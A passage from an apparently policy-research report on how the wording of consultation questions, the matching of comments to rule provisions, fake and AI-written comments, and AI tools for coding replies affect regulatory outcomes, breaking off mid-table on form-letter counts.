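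Some wording effects arise partly because readers make sensible guesses about missing information. In another of Belardinelli's experiments, public employees imagined that they were head teachers choosing attendance software. Some read that 80% of parents and pupils in a survey were satisfied with it, and others that 20% were dissatisfied. On a scale from 0 to 100, average willingness to buy was 81 in the first group and 45 in the second. When a new version made clear that the survey had allowed only those two answers, the averages were 80 and 60, and the gap fell from 36 points to 19. Without that clarification, people who read the 80% figure could not know whether the other 20% were unhappy or neutral.

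The same risk arises with figures for how many people a policy would reach. Belardinelli and colleagues asked employees how much of their working week they would spend choosing a supplier of hot meals for 275 older people. The answers averaged 44% of the week when the 275 were 14% of everyone receiving meals, 45% when they were 31%, and 54% when they were 92%. Whoever writes an option paper can present coverage as a number of people or as a share of a group they choose. Belardinelli notes that employees who wanted wide public support might have had good reason to favour the larger share.

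### How officials and politicians respond to losses and gains

Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem is the framing experiment that researchers have most often repeated with people in government. Participants read that a disease will kill 600 people unless officials act. One group chooses between a programme that will save 200 people for certain and one that has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group chooses between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die for certain, and under the other, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that 600 will. People usually choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

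In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave a version of this problem to staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, which ran British aid at the time. Their survey received 2,878 replies. Sheffer and colleagues gave the problem to 154 members of parliament and 1,557 citizens.

| Who chose | Chose the gamble, lives saved | Chose the gamble, deaths | Difference in points |
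|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Tversky and Kahneman) | 28% | 78% | 50 |
| Italian public employees (Belardinelli) | 18% | 67% | 49 |
| World Bank and UK aid staff (Banuri and colleagues) | 22% | 65% | 43 |
| Members of parliament (Sheffer and colleagues) | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| Citizens in the same three countries (Sheffer and colleagues) | 36% | 71% | 35 |

Expertise and seniority seem to offer little protection against framing. The aid staff's result stayed much the same after Banuri and colleagues allowed for degree subject, salary grade and whether people worked on health. Sheffer and colleagues found no reliable difference when they varied how accountable the politicians would be for their choice. In a separate study of Italian local managers in Belardinelli's thesis, having to justify a decision did not reduce framing effects.

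In the wording given to the aid staff, "4,000 people will be saved" also leaves out what happens to the other 8,000, whereas the version about deaths specifies it. Some of the difference may come from this omission. Still, officials who read option papers face similar omissions, for example when a paper gives the number of jobs a rule would protect but not the number it would put at risk.

Banuri and colleagues then tested whether discussion helps. At a staff retreat, 81 economists from the UK department answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Those who read about deaths had been 17% more likely to choose the gamble, and discussion did not narrow the gap. But both members of each pair had read the same version, so neither could raise the other description. James Druckman reported in 2004 that framing effects weakened or disappeared when people met the opposite description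 or discussed the problem in groups whose members had read different versions. Discussion probably helps when it includes people who see the issue differently, and a consultation can bring such people's views to the officials who run it.

Officials also have to interpret the evidence that respondents send. Banuri and colleagues gave their sample a small table of results and asked which of two conclusions it supported. Everyone saw the same numbers, but some people read that they came from a trial of a skin cream and others that they came from a study of minimum wages. The tempting shortcut of comparing only two of the four numbers led to the wrong answer. Of those who saw the skin cream version, 65% answered correctly, compared with 45% of those who saw the minimum wage version, which is worse than guessing.

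Staff were more likely to misread the table when it contradicted their political views. Those who most strongly favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read it correctly when it showed that minimum wages had hurt the poor. Those who most strongly favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly when it showed that minimum wages had helped the poor. Accuracy rose by 12% after staff discussed the problem in pairs, perhaps because one person could show the other the right calculation, or because everyone was seeing the problem for a second time.

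These results concern individuals. Dercon (2016) cautioned in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, a presentation of the same research, that they do not mean organisations are biased. A department can require a second reader, an independent check on its costings or a paper that gives both gains and losses. The UK government set up the Behavioural Insights Team to apply behavioural research to policy. The team's 2018 report, *Behavioural Government*, lists framing among the main biases in policymaking and argues that governments should change their procedures to counter these biases.

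### Framing artificial intelligence

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in 2025 whether talk of AI as a threat to humanity draws attention away from its present harms. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people to read headlines about catastrophic risks, about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

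A consultation paper on frontier AI that opens with catastrophic risks might therefore raise concern about those risks without reducing respondents' interest in other problems. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about AI, and a person can worry more about a risk without changing their mind about licensing or mandatory testing. Measuring how much answers about a particular rule shift would require a separate experiment that varied the description of that rule.

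### From experiments to consultations

Most people in these experiments had no stake in the question and no time to prepare, whereas many consultation respondents have both a stake and time. A trade association drafts its reply over several weeks, takes legal advice and often rejects the government's options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that strong preferences weaken the bias towards the status quo, and the copyright replies suggest that they can also outweigh the effect of the government naming a preferred option. Campaigners who circulate a template response replace the government's framing with their own. Where thousands of people copy the template, the wording of the official question may have influenced only the person who wrote it.

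Effects as large as those found in experiments are more likely on technical details, where few people already have a view. Respondents who care a great deal about whether AI developers need a licence may have no opinion on how much computing power should trigger a safety duty, and the published number may be the only one that many of them have seen. Individuals who reply without help from an organisation are also more similar to the participants in the experiments, although they chose to reply and so probably care more than average.

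Officials and ministers, who work with the options for months, may be the people most exposed to the framing. The experiments on World Bank staff, public employees and politicians are directly relevant to them. A minister who reads a summary chooses from a short list, with one option marked as preferred and the current law as the benchmark, much as members of parliament did in Sheffer and colleagues' test. But ministers also hear rival numbers and descriptions from colleagues, lobbyists and opponents, and the experiments left these out.

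A shift in the average answer also does not necessarily change the rule, because governments do not set policy by averaging replies. An anchor that moved most respondents' answers by two days would have no effect on a department that was waiting for evidence on costs.

None of these experiments varied the wording of a live consultation. A department could do so cheaply by randomly showing each visitor to its online form one of two versions of a question, then comparing the replies to see how much the wording affected real respondents. It would be harder to find out whether the wording also affected the decision, because the officials who read the replies would know about both versions.

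## How much rules change between proposal and final text

Experiments show how wording shifts a person's answer, but not what a government does with thousands of answers. To find that out, researchers compare documents from real consultations. The United States is the best place to do this, because agencies publish the draft rule, the comments and the final rule. If final rules rarely differed from their drafts, the people who wrote the drafts would have settled most of the outcome. Recent estimates of the share of proposed provisions that disappear before the final rule range from 2% to 68%, largely because researchers use different tests for whether two clauses are the same.

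### Matching comments to clauses

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection so far, with 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The collection was built partly to test how well language models imitate public commenters, but it can also be used to follow single clauses from draft to final rule.

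A language model first split each rule into provisions, meaning single obligations, permissions, prohibitions, conditions or exceptions. One short draft closed part of the Eagle River in Alaska to the public. The model found four provisions in it: nobody may enter, the area is permanently closed, people with the enforcing agency's authorisation are exempt, and an army commander enforces the rule.

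For each rulemaking, the model then received separate numbered lists of the proposed and final provisions. It labelled each proposed provision as the same, modified or removed, and any final provision without a counterpart as added. It was instructed to ignore minor rewording and renumbering, but to treat a new number, deadline or scope as a modification.

Comments need more work because one letter can make many points. Software groups near-identical comments, so 50,000 copies of a campaign letter count once. A model then breaks each distinct comment into separate claims. A search finds claims and provisions with similar meanings, a small trained model discards unlikely pairs, and a larger model classifies each remaining pair as a match or not.

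The accuracy of this last step depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. Spangher and colleagues tested it on net neutrality comments that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, had cited by number. The model's answers agreed with the known matches only 67% of the time, because it treated comments as unrelated to passages they opposed. Agreement rose to 96% when the instructions explained that both supporting and opposing comments count.

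The matching covers fewer comments than the headline number suggests. About 30.6 million of the comments went to the FCC, and the researchers have so far used those only to test the method. The links between comments and provisions come from roughly 8.3 million readable comments on regulations.gov, the government's main comment site. The filter that discards unlikely pairs also performed very badly in tests on six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, although each test contained at most 25 true matches.

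### How much of a draft survives

Spangher and colleagues found provisions in both the draft and the final text of 6,954 dockets, each the file for one rulemaking. Agencies kept 80,246 proposed provisions unchanged, modified 12,466 and dropped 70,279, so about 57% survived in some form. They also added 71,857 provisions that had no counterpart in the draft, about 44% of the provisions in the final text.

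Two other studies count provisions in much the same way and reach very different totals.

| Study | Rules compared | Test for a match | Proposed provisions with a counterpart in the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* | 954 pairs from many agencies, 2016–2026 | Similar wording and sentence structure | 32% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 dockets from many agencies, 2016–2026 | A language model's judgement of meaning | 57% |
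| Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?* | 29 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2010–2022 | Moderate similarity between texts | 98% |

Leahey's software breaks each sentence into who acts, whether they must or may, what they do, and to what. A clause that an agency rewrites from scratch does not count as a match even if its meaning is unchanged, as Leahey acknowledges. Fan and Yao counted a provision as dropped only if nothing in the final rule resembled it beyond a fairly low threshold. Clauses in the same rule share a lot of vocabulary, so almost any provision probably resembles something in the final rule closely enough to pass that threshold.

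The share of provisions left unchanged is less disputed, at 49% in DOCKET and about 48% in the EPA study. The main disagreement is over whether agencies rewrite the other half or replace it. Leahey found that agencies removed proposed provisions more than six times as often as they modified them, and concludes that the process works more as a filter than as line-by-line editing. The ratio in DOCKET was similar, between five and six to one, but Fan and Yao's figures strongly suggest editing.

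Text similarity is a poor guide to how much a change matters. An edit from "30 days" to "90 days" barely alters the wording but could greatly change what a company has to do. Fan and Yao read the 116 most heavily discussed provisions that their software had marked as edited or modified, and judged whether each change would require a regulated firm to behave differently. The software had classed 58 of the provisions as light edits, but after the researchers' review only 15 were in that category.

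Some matching errors raise the 57% survival rate and others lower it. When Spangher and colleagues had a model sort the modified provisions by type of change, 24% turned out to be pairs on different topics. Removing all of them would lower the survival rate only to about 55%, because agencies modified so few provisions. Missed pairs matter more. The method tends to miss provisions that an agency split, moved or renumbered, and each miss is counted as one "dropped" and one "added" provision. If a tenth of the dropped provisions had really survived, the survival rate would be 61%, and if a quarter had, it would be 68%.

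The true survival rate is more likely to be above 57% than below it. The totals of dropped and added provisions are nearly equal, which could mean that the matching missed many pairs, or that agencies replaced one clause with another. A stronger model, told to flag only clear cases, found 1,966 missed pairs. One researcher checked ten pairings by hand and agreed with all ten, but that would happen about one time in nine even if a fifth of all pairings were wrong.

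In the same sorting exercise, another 39% of modifications were cosmetic or only clarified a definition. So by DOCKET's count, agencies kept a provision but changed its substance in only about 3% of cases. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to move a threshold slightly, though some of the "dropped" thresholds may have reappeared elsewhere with a new number.

These percentages also don't account for how much is at stake in each provision or rule. More than half of DOCKET's final rules come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the EPA, and many are routine, such as orders to inspect a particular aircraft part. The percentages also exclude the most drastic change, an agency abandoning its draft, because an abandoned draft has no final text.

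Researchers can instead measure change by a rule's estimated costs and benefits, as the Cato Institute's *What Agency Improves Rulemaking Most* does for roughly 70 rules. Between proposal and final text, the average rule's estimated benefits rose by $127 million and its estimated costs fell by $61 million. But the estimated costs of one ozone rule fell by $13.6 billion, while those of the whole sample fell by only $4.3 billion, so the other rules' combined costs rose by more than $9 billion.

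### What commenters get

To find out whether comments led to the changes, Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 cases in which the software had linked a comment to a provision in the final rule. A language model compared each comment with the draft and final text. Agencies had taken wording from 10.8% of the matched comments on modified provisions, and addressed another 11.8% in their own words. For added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%.

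The FAA proposed a restricted area of airspace that the military could activate on any weekday with a week's notice. A commenter noted that it would be active on fewer than 36 days a year and argued that temporary restrictions would be more suitable. The final rule capped use at 36 days a year but did not adopt the commenter's alternative. The commenter may have taken the 36-day figure from official documents.

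In the other case, the Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when staff had loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. A commenter wanted a notice only when a wheelchair was not on board. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers before the door closes whether their wheelchair is on the plane, including whether it was too big to fit. The commenter appears to have partly persuaded the department.

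The uptake rates cover only comments that resemble something in the final rule. If a commenter asks for a new clause and the agency refuses, the final rule usually has no clause to match, so the request drops out of the calculation. This probably explains some of the higher rate for added provisions. It also means that a commenter's chance of getting a new clause must be lower than 26%.

Labelling errors matter less. An annotator who couldn't see the model's labels confirmed 80% of the cases the model had marked as direct uptake, and correcting for this would reduce the rates to about 9% and 21%. But the same annotator found borrowed language in most of the cases the model had not marked as direct uptake, so the model may have missed as many cases as it wrongly included. The annotator saw shared phrases highlighted, which may have made borrowing look more common than it was.

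Agencies also explain in writing how they dealt with comments. According to Spangher and colleagues, agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Most of the remaining responses only acknowledged the comment or were unclear. Agencies adopted wording from 74% of the comments they agreed with and from under 3% of those they rejected.

Results like these are often contrasted with Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. As Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues summarise Love's explanation in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy, and they often cite comments they reject,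 particularly those from well-resourced groups.

The two studies' findings are closer than their titles and summaries suggest. Spangher and colleagues call regulators "often responsive" because they fully or partly agreed with 36% of the comments they answered. Love emphasises that roughly 67% of citations lead to no change, which means about a third do. The Mercatus Center study of economically important rules gives a similar figure, with changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. In that study, agencies changed the text for more than half of the comments that only asked for clearer language, but for far fewer of those that asked for a different policy. Arguments about a rule's legal basis received the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

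Comments do not necessarily cause most changes. Fan and Yao matched comments to only 684 of the 12,243 proposed provisions in the EPA rulemakings they studied. The agency revised more than 6,000 provisions, so at least about nine in ten revised provisions had no matched comment. They suggest other sources of change, including review by the White House budget office, second thoughts among agency staff, statutory deadlines and lawsuits.

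That result probably understates what organisations achieve, because they often send their arguments as attachments, which could easily be missing from the count. More than half of the EPA's comments consist only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao recovered text from a sample of 1,634.

The EPA changed 69.0% of the provisions that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Within a single rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so much of the gap may come from some rulemakings being both more contested and more likely to change. Opposition did not make revision more likely than support did. The agency revised 62.3% of provisions with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a different pattern from what would be expected if it simply followed the balance of opinion.

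### Whose comments count

Political scientists studied these questions long before software could match texts. In 1998, Marissa Golden compared comments with outcomes on 11 rules at three agencies. She found little sign that business had undue influence, even though businesses sent most of the comments on many of the rules. Agencies tended to listen to commenters who already supported their position. But in 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied a larger sample of 40 mostly low-profile rules and about 1,700 comments, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not.

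Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later studied comments on financial rules made after the 2008 crisis. They found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more likely to see the text change in their favour. This could reflect expertise as much as political favour, because wealthier organisations can pay lawyers to draft usable wording.

Mass letter campaigns seem to help much less. Steven Balla and colleagues found in 2022 that such campaigns had little measurable effect on the EPA's final rules.

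Researchers studying the European Union have mostly asked whose preferences the outcome matches, an approach known as preference attainment. Heike Klüver studied 56 legislative proposals and about 2,700 interest groups. Klüver used software to place each group's consultation response and the Commission's texts on a single scale based on their wording, and counted a group as successful if the policy moved closer to its position. Groups did better when the whole coalition pushing in the same direction together supplied more information, represented more citizens and had more economic weight, so a small group could win by being on the same side as strong ones.

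Adriana Bunea's 2013 study of EU environmental policy suggests that groups did better when their views lay near the middle of those expressed. The formal models predict this when many people can make proposals, but it would also happen if officials had drafted a compromise before anyone replied. Preference attainment can't separate these explanations, because a group that wanted what the Commission was going to do anyway scores as highly as one that changed the Commission's mind. Tran and colleagues note that Carpenter made the same point about business influence, arguing that a rule which suits an industry does not prove that the industry captured the regulator.

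### Influence before the draft

A provision can stay unchanged because its critics failed, or because the people who cared about it had already helped to write it. Comparing the draft with the final text doesn't distinguish between the two. The more a group influences the draft, the less it needs to ask for later, so studies of comments will tend to miss the most influential participants.

William West interviewed agency officials about how they develop rules and reported in 2009 that they make most of the important choices before publishing a proposal. Outsiders take part before publication mainly by invitation or through existing contacts. Officials have good reason to settle things early, because a large change after publication means repeating much of the work of commissioning analysis, clearing the text with other offices and defending it to their superiors.

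A 2011 study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters counted the informal contacts recorded in the EPA's files for about 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Before proposing a rule, the agency had an average of 84 such contacts with industry and fewer than one with public-interest groups. Some imbalance is to be expected, because the agency needed technical data that only factory owners had. Even so, public-interest groups had almost no chance to discuss the options at this stage.

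American agencies sometimes publish an advance notice, which asks for views before they have drafted a rule, much like a call for evidence. In a 2009 study of the Department of Transportation, Keith Naughton and colleagues found that comments on these notices could shape what the department later proposed. Yackee's work on off-the-record lobbying suggests that private contacts have a similar effect.

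This evidence is thinner than the survival rates, but it matters more for the question of who writes the options. The survival studies all start with a draft rule, and by then an American agency has usually chosen among the main alternatives. A British option paper comes earlier in the process, so DOCKET's 57% can't be applied to it. The nearest American equivalent is the advance notice, but nobody has tracked individual provisions from advance notices to final rules on DOCKET's scale.

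### Why the effect of framing stays hidden

Measuring the effect of framing requires comparing outcomes when an agency describes the same policy in two ways. Each docket usually contains only one description, so a high survival rate could mean that the draft influenced the outcome, that the agency anticipated opinion well, or that it had already made its decision. DOCKET's 6,954 dockets don't solve this problem, because a larger sample doesn't supply the missing comparison.

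The data also omit most of the framing. Spangher and colleagues extracted the instructions in each rule and deliberately left out the agency's reasons for them. Agencies use the explanatory text around a draft to describe the problem, set out the alternatives they rejected and ask their questions. Two drafts with the same provisions but opposite explanations would therefore look identical in the dataset.

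Commenters mostly write about what the agency has proposed. In DOCKET only about a fifth of proposed provisions attracted any matched comment, and the matching can't link a comment to a provision the agency never proposed. The figures therefore poorly capture commenters who argue for a completely different approach, even though their experience would reveal the most about the limits a draft imposes.

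Agencies also choose their drafts with the reaction in mind. *Feasibility and Feedback*, a paper presented in April 2026, models this choice together with the choice of how long to accept comments. An agency that proposes the rule it expects to end up with will show a high survival rate, and one that proposes more than it expects to keep will show a low one, although each may get exactly the rule it intended. American courts also limit how far a final rule may depart from its draft, so some provisions may survive for legal reasons.

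The choice of whether to consult affects which rules are in the sample. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) describes recent moves to restrict public comment, including faster procedures for drafting laws at the European Commission and the Trump administration's use of a legal exception to repeal regulations without public comment. If governments skip consultation when they least want to change their minds, the rules in the data will look more open to influence than rules in general.

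Researchers might still be able to use American records to repeat the comparison between the two British employment rights on a larger scale. They could pair similar rules from the same agency, one whose draft named a single threshold and one whose draft gave a range, and check whether final figures are closer together when the draft named a single threshold. The same objection would apply, because agencies probably publish ranges when they are less sure of the answer.

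## Who responds, and how the responses are counted

Suppose a government asks whether AI developers should need a licence to train models on copyright works, and 95% of the creators who reply say yes, compared with 10% of the developers. If creators send 90% of the replies, the headline figure is 86.5% in favour. If each group sends half, the figure is 52.5%, even though opinion within each group is the same. The majority disappears once creators send fewer than about 47% of the replies.

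A government could weight each group, but it would first have to decide how much each should count. Weighting by headcount favours creators, because there are far more of them, while equal weights give a few thousand developers as much say as all the creators together. The government can avoid this choice by publishing the results for each group separately.

Weights also can't correct for who replies within a group. Suppose only 60% of creators want a licence, but those who do are thirteen times as likely to reply as those who don't. About 95% of the creators' replies will then be in favour. A ratio like that is possible when very few people reply, because most who do are worried or an organisation has asked them to reply. Pollsters reduce this problem by choosing whom to ask.

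A government can still learn things from a consultation that it can't learn from a poll. One hospital may explain that a proposed deadline falls in the middle of a software upgrade, and that point is just as valid if nobody else makes it. Different groups raise different points. In the American comments that Spangher and colleagues analysed, industry wrote mainly about costs and jobs (63%), law firms about legal authority (67%) and labour unions most often about safety (39%). Without the unions' comments, officials would probably read less about safety, whatever the percentages for and against a proposal.

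American law reflects this view of comments as information. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Stuart Shapiro, a former White House budget official, says in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* that a comment period is "not a plebiscite".

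### Who replied to three consultations on AI

Very few people replied to any of the three AI consultations that Aaronson and Moreno compared, which took place in 2023 and 2024.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Submissions per million people | about 19 | about 1.4 | about 1 |
| Time allowed | nine weeks | just over a week | five weeks |
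| Share sent by firms | 24% of published replies | 25% (private sector, including unions) | 9% |

The American agency publicised its request through the official register and speeches at Washington think tanks. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry announced its consultation on its website and social media but did not attach the draft plan, and one respondent complained that the plan was hard to find. Australia's industry department also held roundtables and an online town hall, which together had 549 participants, more than the number of written submissions.

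Outreach alone may not explain Australia's higher turnout. The consultation overlapped with a royal commission's report on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, and Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made people keener to take part. Most of the American replies came from individuals, but not necessarily from the general public. Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as mostly insiders with a stake in whether AI models should be open, and the anonymous ones strongly favoured openness.

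The researchers judged that none of the three governments was responsive to feedback. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the replies and incorporated relevant points, but it did not mark any changes in the document. The American report mentioned the consultation without showing how it had affected the conclusions.

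The verdict seems harsh on Australia. Its interim response, published five months after the consultation closed, linked particular submissions to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. Respondents could at least see how officials had interpreted their points, though this doesn't show that the submissions led to the measures.

### What commenters on AI put in evidence

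Companies might also gain influence by supplying regulators with more technical information than anyone else can. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 AI dockets from ten US agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those under two pages, near-identical copies and supplementary files. They then used a language model to extract each comment's citations and compared the citations across types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

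Businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of organisation. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources, a trade association between six and seven, and a university or civil society group more than nine. Individuals cited between two and three. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

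This is some evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research, at least in written comments. But citations are a narrow measure of evidence, because a developer that describes its own testing or costs may cite nothing and still tell the agency something nobody else knows. The study also didn't measure whether the citations affected regulators, and companies can make their case in private meetings.

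These results leave out most of the people who commented. The two-page minimum alone removed 10,452 comments, about three quarters of the total, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. The minimum makes sense in a study of citations, but an agency that used it to decide which comments to read would miss most of those from individuals. Spangher and colleagues found that nearly one in ten comments from individuals was technical.

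### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster access. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reported.

According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, a secret campaign by the largest broadband companies, which wanted the net neutrality rules repealed, produced about 8.5 million fake comments. One college student in California, who opposed repeal, apparently submitted about 7.7 million more. The industry campaign had hired lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers, to find people willing to put their names to a comment, but most of the firms fabricated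 the consent. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

The FCC knew about suspicious comments before it voted. Members of Congress asked it to postpone voting until it had reviewed the record, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Pai's Response to Members of Congress*, but the commissioners voted for repeal in December 2017. The FCC later said that it "did not rely on or cite" comments that only stated a position, and that it had invited people whose names had been misused to file a statement. Fortune (2018) reported that Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who voted against repeal, accused the agency of hiding what it knew about the fraud.

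The FCC gave no weight to bare statements of support or opposition, so the fake comments probably did little to change its decision. But the same policy excluded millions of genuine comments. In 2018 Ryan Singel of Stanford examined the roughly 800,000 comments that software had identified as unique, and estimated that 99.7% opposed repeal. The commenters chose to write, so this figure is no more reliable as a measure of public opinion than any other consultation percentage. It does show that a government can reject an almost unanimous set of individually written comments.

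The reported number of comments can be inflated. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a box on the main American comment site that let people who attached a file enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999. The site added that number to the public total. They tested this on one docket and raised its count from 310 to over a million by the next day. The site's operator removed the question in September 2026 but did not correct old totals. The listing for a maintenance order covering one aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted.

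### Comments written by AI

The net neutrality fraud was easy to detect partly because the same few texts appeared under millions of names. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, warned in 2021 that AI would make it possible to produce large numbers of comments that look genuine. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, had already done this in 2019, when he used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments on the official site, and people who tried to tell them from comments written by people did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

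Campaigners now use such tools in real disputes. In 2025, when the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area considered rules to phase out gas heaters, it received more than 20,000 messages opposing them through CiviClick, which sells AI-assisted campaigning. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff contacted a small sample of the apparent senders, and at least three said they had not written. The regulator's board narrowly rejected the rules. The messages may have influenced the board, but gas companies and business groups were also lobbying it.

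Officials often cannot tell how a suspicious message was produced. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*, an August 2026 news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, described officials in several American communities receiving large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, but did not establish whether AI had written them.

Using AI to write a comment is also different from inventing its sender. A care worker who asks a chatbot to turn rough notes into a letter is a real respondent with real experience, and might not have replied otherwise. The Los Angeles messages are troubling because some people had not agreed to send them.

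To see what AI adds when it comments without such notes, Spangher and colleagues built a test called DOCKETBench from 558 American dockets. They gave five models a proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the answers with what people had written. The models matched human style and ways of arguing fairly well. But without special instructions, only 18% to 30% of their claims matched one that a person had made. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% for people, and drew on personal experience in under 1%, compared with 6% for people.

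To see which commenters the models' points agreed with, the researchers also recorded whether a model and a commenter agreed when both addressed the same issue. In these results, "government" means public bodies that sent comments, such as state agencies.

| Model | Agreed most often with | Agreed least often with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Government, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | Government, 65% | Labour unions, 48% |
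| GPT-5 | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government, 68% | Expert organisations, 40% |

Other human commenters also tend to disagree with unions, but the models disagreed with them more. Telling the GPT models to write as a particular type of commenter changed their agreement with any group by only a few points. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of a draft rule leads models to write more like lawyers and officials. GPT-5 had the smallest gap of the five models. All five are now more than a year old, so newer models may behave differently.

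### Coding, summarising and automated reading

Officials usually count open answers by coding them, which means reading a sample, drawing up a list of themes and tagging each reply with the themes it contains. The list of themes can affect the result much as a list of options does. Suppose 40% of respondents ask for creators to have more control over their work, half of them through licences and half through payment, and 30% mention innovation. Innovation ranks second if officials code the requests for control as one theme, but first if they code them as two themes of 20% each.

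Officials rarely give replies explicit weights, but calling one reply "detailed", or writing "many respondents" instead of "some respondents", has a similar effect. Anyone checking an official summary of the replies needs the list of themes, the number of replies under each, and the replies themselves.

The work of analysing replies grows with their number. Marcum and Paine found that the main American site published an average of 1.52 million comments a year on proposed rules from 2016 to 2025, compared with about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015. Most of the increase came from a few dockets with very large responses. At least seven federal agencies say they use AI to help analyse comments. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments.

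The UK government's Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to sort answers to open consultation questions. A language model proposes themes from the answers, officials edit the list, and the model then tags each answer. The Scottish Government first used it in 2025, on about 2,000 replies to a consultation about cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the tags by hand and found that the differences from their own barely affected the ranking of themes. The tool later sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which is less than two seconds per reply, so they cannot have read every reply.

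Ranking themes accurately is a weak test of a model that analyses consultation replies, because errors that barely change the counts for common themes can badly distort the counts for rare ones. Suppose 25,000 of 50,000 replies complain about bills and 50 point out a particular legal flaw. A model tags all of these correctly but also wrongly applies each tag to 1% of the other replies. It will count 25,250 complaints about bills, which is almost right, and about 550 replies about the legal flaw, which is eleven times the true number. If the model instead misses rare points, officials may never see the flaw. A better check would be to have lawyers or engineers read a random sample of replies in full and list any important point missing from the summary.

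Canada also used language models when it consulted on its next AI strategy in October 2025. The government gave people 30 days and received more than 11,000 replies, then used models from several companies to sort the answers by theme, with officials reviewing the results. Using several models lets officials see where the results differ, though the models could all miss the same things. The questions had already set much of the structure. They covered eight areas, including research, adoption by industry, commercialisation and investment, with one area for safety and public trust. Civil society groups objected to the short deadline and the emphasis on industry, and some organised their own consultation. Even when models sort replies accurately under the government's headings, objections to the headings themselves can be lost.

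Spangher and colleagues argue from their DOCKETBench results that a model that favours procedural readings could summarise 100,000 comments as what a typical lawyer would have said. But they tested models that wrote comments, and a model that summarises comments is given the unions' arguments. It could still describe them too briefly or classify a safety complaint as one about costs. Officials could test for this by giving a model replies with known contents and checking whether it omits more points from some groups than from others.

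Legal challenges may push agencies towards such tests. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports warnings from former American officials that courts may overturn rules made with the help of AI.

### Counting template responses separately

Anyone who publishes a count of consultation responses has to decide how to treat form letters. In 2026 the White House budget office proposed that political appointees review federal grants before agencies award them. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, used a language model to classify about 51,000 of the public comments on the proposal. Nearly nine in ten supportive comments came from a single form letter, while form letters of any kind accounted for about one in eight opposing comments.

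| Comments counted | Supporting | Opposing | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
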